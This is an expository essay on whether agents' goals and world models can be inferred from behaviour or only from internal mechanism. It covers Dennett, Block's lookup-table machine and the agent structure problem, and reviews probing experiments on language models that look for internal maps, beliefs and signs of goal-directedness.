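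*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, even one that sees nothing at all. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states. An agent has to know the odds to choose the better bet, even if it never finds out whether it won. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world.

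Nayebi studies goals of this second kind and proves that a successful agent must remember enough to separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions. Histories that no such prediction could separate belong to the same causal state of the environment. Success therefore reveals something about the agent's memory, but different hidden worlds can still produce the same behaviour. Even knowing the transition probabilities perfectly wouldn't settle every causal question. If heating warms the room 30% of the time and not heating warms it 10% of the time, we can't tell from these numbers whether a room that stayed cold with the heat on would have warmed with it off.

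### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Observers often can't set a system's goals or test it in every environment. For such cases, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives limits on what a system might choose in a changed environment. The paper assumes that the system maximises a known utility according to its own causal model of the world. It also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

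In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Someone then proposes using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients already had that level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half.

The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It could expect treatment 1 to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. The expected advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90–100% for treatment 1 and 45–55% for treatment 0. The observer could then be sure the AI wouldn't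 choose treatment 0.

Watching the system in more environments can narrow these ranges, provided it is grounded in those too. But if the system knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether such a system means to be unfair, in the sense of believing that a patient would do better or worse if they belonged to a different group, because anything it does is consistent with believing that this would make no difference.

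These limits assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. Suppose instead that the medical AI has learned its own concept of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's concept. The guaranteed limits on the advantage of treatment 1 then widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two concepts are related, the limits are −1 and 1, the full range of possible values.

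## Whether goals lie in behaviour or in the mechanism behind it

If the medical AI has its own concept of health, that concept might be stored inside the system, or it might be only a pattern in the system's choices. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that a pattern is enough. On his view, any system is a genuine believer if one can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

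### Dennett's case

The intentional stance restricts attributions much more than the teleo-environments of McGregor and colleagues do. A system ought to believe roughly the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. The desires it ought to have begin with basic ones such as survival and comfort. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. If a heater controller is said to want an uncomfortable room and to believe that heaters lower the temperature, both the desire and the belief need such an explanation.

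Dennett considers the objection that this still makes everything a believer. A lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there, which would account for its not moving. He replies that the attribution gives us no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. In chess, by contrast, a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so knowing that the player wants to win rules out most of the legal moves.

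The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection, in which Martians can predict all human behaviour from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, which suggests that beliefs are only a convenience for observers with limited abilities. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but might not see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In his view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

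Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to explain what makes such a pattern real. A frame of 900 dots might alternate groups of ten black and ten white dots to form vertical bars. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead send a short rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. If noise has flipped 1% of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25% noise it takes about 730, and at 50% it takes all 900, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone can find it.

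Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off or stay off. One can build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer could then predict the grid by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out White's best move and look for the cells that represent it. The second method can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the computer, but it takes far less work. Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, so the goal-based description can't be a guess about an unseen cause.

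### Rival patterns and the unique minimal model

Dennett accepts that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones and Brown each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants, and each correctly predicts 90 of her next 100 choices between two options. They are both right in 85 cases and both wrong in 5. In the other 10 they disagree, and each is right half the time. If neither can find any regularity in when the other is right, each can treat their own errors as noise. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about whose theory describes Ella's real desires, even if the disputed choices are very important.

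This need not conflict with the uniqueness of the ε-transducer. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review piece on a book by Dennett, mentions a proof that causal states are unique and leaves open what this means for Dennett. The proof compares only models that predict as well as the entire past does, and Jones and Brown both give up some accuracy for simplicity. A maximally predictive model would give even odds in the ten disputed cases and so would score better than either of them, but it wouldn't show who was right about Ella's desires.

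### What Dennett says about mechanism

Dennett thinks behaviour can show a pattern of beliefs and desires without a matching pattern in the brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs are written in the brain in a kind of internal language. Dennett replies that natural selection can favour a rule of thought without anything inside the animal representing it, just as a bird's wings conform to aerodynamic principles without representing them.

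Dennett thinks that rich behaviour is some evidence about mechanism. A thermostat's controller would work equally well in a water tank. But if engineers gave it an eye to spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel, it would be much harder to find another job that the same internal organisation could do. That organisation would also be harder to build, because a 10% increase in the range of inputs or outputs can multiply a system's internal complexity many times over. Brains are small and fast, so Dennett infers that they must use some compact, general method of representation. He thinks the best available guess is something like a language of thought.

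### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its designers have worked out every possible conversation up to some fixed length and stored a sensible reply for every point in each. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. Someone who talked to it would think it intelligent, but Block holds that the only intelligence involved is that of its designers.

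One can make the same argument about goals. Suppose the stored replies are those of a skilled car salesman. Every reply helps sell the car, but nothing in the machine compares replies to see which would help. Chess programs use tables of this kind for endgames with few pieces. To build one, programmers work backwards from checkmate through every position, and a program that consults the table can play perfectly without looking ahead.

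Such tables soon become impossibly large. If there are k possible inputs at each step, there are kᵗ input histories of length t. A table that covers every history up to T steps therefore has

k + k² + … + kᵀ = k(kᵀ − 1)/(k − 1) rows,

which is close to kᵀ when k is large. For the heater controller, with three possible readings, a table covering twenty steps has about 5.2 billion rows. The first engineer's table needs only six because it uses the last output as a memory. If a conversation has thirty exchanges and a person can make any of a thousand remarks in each, the table has about 10⁹⁰ rows, or ten billion for every atom in the observable universe.

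A defender of Dennett can say that a machine this large will never exist. This is a good reply to someone who worries about being fooled by one, because anything that fits in a room and converses well for an hour must work some other way. It doesn't refute psychologism, which requires only that such a machine be possible. The size of the table makes behaviour good evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't show that behaviour is all there is to intelligence or to having a goal.

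Another reply is that the machine's behaviour can reveal that it uses a lookup table, but this works only for facts that the machine never receives as input. If someone asks who won this morning's election, it can only print an answer that its designers wrote before the vote. But if the person first types in the result, the table has a row for it, as it has for every other possible result.

Dennett could also accept that Block's machine has beliefs and desires, since it meets his definition for as long as the lookup table lasts. Many people find this absurd, and Block's argument relies on that reaction. Intuitions about a machine larger than the universe may not be very reliable, but the chess table exists, and few people would say it wants to win.

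### The number of states and the length of the program

The ε-transducer can't settle this dispute, because it is the same for a table and for any other system with the same behaviour, as it was for the two heater builds. Its size doesn't show whether the system could be a mere table either, because the number of causal states can be very different from the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

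| Behaviour | Causal states | Shortest program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heater controller | 2 | Very short |
| Clock that ticks once every 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 2¹⁰⁰ | Very short |
| Fixed answers, chosen by coin toss, to each of 2²⁰ questions | 1 | About a million bits |
| Perfect chess, with the full position as input | 1 | Short, but far too slow to run |

The clock must track a very large number of steps, but its rule is simple. The question-answerer needs no memory of past events, but its program must contain about a million arbitrary answers. Neither has an apparent goal. Perfect chess has the same number of causal states as the question-answerer but a much shorter program, because the rules of chess and an exhaustive search are enough to produce every move.

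The length of the shortest program is also a property of the behaviour, not of the machine. If Block's designers stored the replies that a particular person would give, a program that simulates that person would produce the same conversations. The behaviour would then have a short description compared with the table, however many rows the table has. To learn that a machine isn't a table, one has to examine the machine, though measuring its size may be enough.

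A compact mechanism might not contain a goal. The first engineer's six rules are compact, and so are the programs that generate apparently random numbers on most computers. Dennett mentions these programs as an example of a short description that is hard to see in the output. A compact mechanism can't be a giant table, but it could be either a planner or a clever set of reactions.

### The agent structure problem

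A more promising idea is that a system must plan if it is compact *and* succeeds in a wide range of situations. This is one approach to the agent structure problem, which the web page *Agent structure problem* describes as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the question in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. Altair (2024) set out to make the conjecture precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

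The claim that agent-like behaviour probably comes from a planner is hard to make precise because each part needs a definition. Agent-like behaviour can't just mean behaviour that is optimal for some task, since even a jammed switch meets that condition. One could instead require success at many tasks chosen in advance, but a large enough lookup table would succeed at all of them. Measuring probability in a way that favours small mechanisms might exclude the table. One would then have to show that most of the small mechanisms that succeed are planners, using a definition of "planner" that settles cases like Leela Chess Zero's network, which uses information about later moves without running a separate search program.

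The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. A giant lookup table with the same behaviour as the agent would take the same bets, so we would recover the same model of the environment from it, even though the table uses no such model to choose its outputs.

Millhouse (2021) suggests changing Dennett's criterion so that it applies to the physical system as well as its behaviour. He argues that when a system really has a particular pattern, a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. If a chess program stores its evaluation of each move, a short program can read those evaluations from its memory. If the system is a table that lists only the best moves, the interpreting program has to work out the evaluations itself. The test is less useful for the heater controller, because the planner's costs are so easy to calculate that a short program could supply them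 for either build.

### Interpreting internal states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define what it takes to interpret internal states as beliefs. Suppose a machine in state m receives input x and moves to state f(m, x). An interpretation has two parts: a model κ of how some hidden state of the world produces inputs and changes, and a map ψ that assigns each machine state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's state always changes as Bayes' rule requires:

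ψ(h′ | f(m, x)) = Σ_h ψ(h | m) κ(x, h′ | h) / Σ_h Σ_k ψ(h | m) κ(x, k | h).

Here κ(x, h′ | h) is the probability that the world, in hidden state h, produces input x and moves to h′. The right-hand side is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing x. The equation applies only to inputs that have nonzero probability under the attributed belief.

The heater controller has many consistent interpretations. Suppose the hidden state is the weather, which is either chilly or mild. Middling readings are equally likely in both and leave the weather unchanged. After a cold reading, the weather is chilly with probability p, and after a hot reading it is mild with probability p. We can then interpret the "on" state as the belief that the weather is chilly with probability p, and the "off" state as the belief that it is mild with probability p. A cold reading should produce the "on" belief, a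 hot one the "off" belief, and a middling one should change nothing, which is how the controller's state changes.

The interpretation works for every value of p. At p = 1 the controller is always certain about the weather, and at p = 0.6 it is only slightly more confident than not. At p = 0.1 it takes a cold reading as a sign of mild weather. An even simpler interpretation, which works for any machine, has just one hidden state, so the controller's belief never changes.

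Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal. The machine's output in each state must be an optimal action, given the belief attributed to that state and some reward. This rules out some combinations of belief and goal, but does not leave a unique one. If p = 0.9, the heater controller is optimal for a reward of 1 whenever it heats in chilly weather or stays off in mild weather, but if p = 0.1, it is optimal for the opposite reward. Even an observer who sees every internal state can swap both the belief and the goal and still interpret the controller as optimal.

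The table and the planner also have the same interpretations if we describe them only by their state at the end of each step, because in both that state is just the last output. To tell them apart, the observer has to look at how each one computes its output, and can test this by changing something inside it. Reversing the sign of the planner's discomfort penalty would alter four of its six responses at once, making it heat hot rooms and leave cold ones unheated. An engineer would have to rewrite four rows of the table to get the same result.

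This kind of intervention is good evidence of a stored goal only if it doesn't change the system's information about the world. Swapping the sensor's hot and cold wires would reverse the same four responses in either build. Likewise, if an experimenter found an internal change that redirected a neural network's behaviour, they would need to show that it changed what the network pursues rather than what it detects.

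### Classifying networks by how they were trained

Researchers who look inside neural networks usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard question the assumptions behind using probes to find goals, and what a probe finds does depend on what researchers train it to predict. Some researchers have looked for signs that a network has a goal at all, without specifying which one.

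*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a classifier to do this. Besides the taxi experiment described earlier, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. They gave half the environments a policy that was optimal for a randomly chosen reward, and the other half a random policy. If the classifier gives a policy probability P of belonging to the first group, the policy's goal-directedness score is P/(1 − P). A policy with P = 0.8 scores 4.

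The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies stayed put less often, and they tended to visit states with more exits. These clues weren't enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over many states.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on a set of school mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They treated this as an analogue of dense and sparse rewards. They trained a classifier on the copies' internal activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the every-token models. Its accuracy on the every-token models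 was above 70%.

The classifier detected a difference in how the copies were trained, but this doesn't identify a goal. All the copies were learning to predict the text of mathematics solutions, and they differed only in how much of each text they received feedback on.

The taxi experiments give more reason for doubt. Xu and Rivera changed the actions of trained taxi policies in about 70 to 80 of 500 states, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have fallen sharply, but the classifiers gave the damaged policies roughly the same scores as the originals. The classifiers also labelled policies trained on the standard taxi reward as having dense rewards, although most of that reward comes from a single successful delivery. Xu and Rivera describe these tests as inconclusive.

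### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for an internal representation of the grid in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers recorded the model's activations before and after it reasoned about its next move, and trained probes on them to predict what was in each square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

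On grids 11 squares wide, the best probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations. The decoded maps represented walls poorly and often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal. But even on grids 15 squares wide, the most likely position for the agent or the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one.

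The researchers then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In an open grid, if the goal isn't in the agent's row or column, two of the four possible moves are optimal. Many wrong moves would therefore count as optimal by chance on a map with the goal in the wrong place. In mazes, where fewer moves can be optimal, the figure was only 37.4%. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid (about 87%) than in the decoded one (82.5%). The researchers suggest that this is partly because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several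 candidate positions, more moves were optimal on the decoded maps than in the real grid, but extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

They also tried to decode the model's plans. Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. The best version predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. From activations recorded before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, which is far from reliable but better than the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing. But the map became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

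To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. So the probes show that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it in the form they decode.

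The researchers found something closest to a belief. The probe's "goal" label marks where the goal square is, and a model told to *avoid* that square would also need to represent its position. The decoded moves predict what the model will do, but not why. Neither probe detects what makes the model head towards the square instead of away from it.

### Beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich and colleagues have stronger evidence that a network uses the states they found, partly because they built the process the network had to predict. They connected two small transducers so that each one's outputs were the other's inputs, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the resulting stream of symbols. The transformer never saw the transducers' memory states. An ideal observer would have to infer these states from the symbols and would hold a belief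 about each transducer, meaning a probability distribution over its possible memory states.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if an observer's beliefs about the transducers start out independent, they stay independent as the observer sees more symbols. The observer can therefore track each transducer separately, which takes far less memory. In one experiment, agents pass messages round a circle, and the belief about each agent takes 8 numbers. For five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers, whereas a general joint belief could take 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048.

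The transformers learned to do this. For the pair of transducers, a linear probe reconstructed both beliefs from the transformer's final layer, accounting for at least 99.2% of their variation. With three or more agents in the circle, the transformer's activations varied in almost exactly as many directions as separate beliefs would require. For five agents, a joint representation would have needed 124 directions to capture 95% of the variation, about eleven times as many.

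The researchers also changed these beliefs directly. They replaced the part of the activations that represented one transducer with the belief a different symbol sequence would have produced. The transformer's next prediction then moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. Partial replacements moved it part of the way. This worked for the pair in the main experiment, but not for every process they tried.

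These beliefs are predictive states, much like the causal states of an ε-transducer. The transformer holds them about the transducers, and neither transducer needs to have a goal. Holding separate beliefs about the two doesn't show that the transformer has discovered two agents in any richer sense, since one can describe even rainfall and river levels as two transducers in a feedback loop. The same process may have several such descriptions, and these don't determine which one a transformer would learn.
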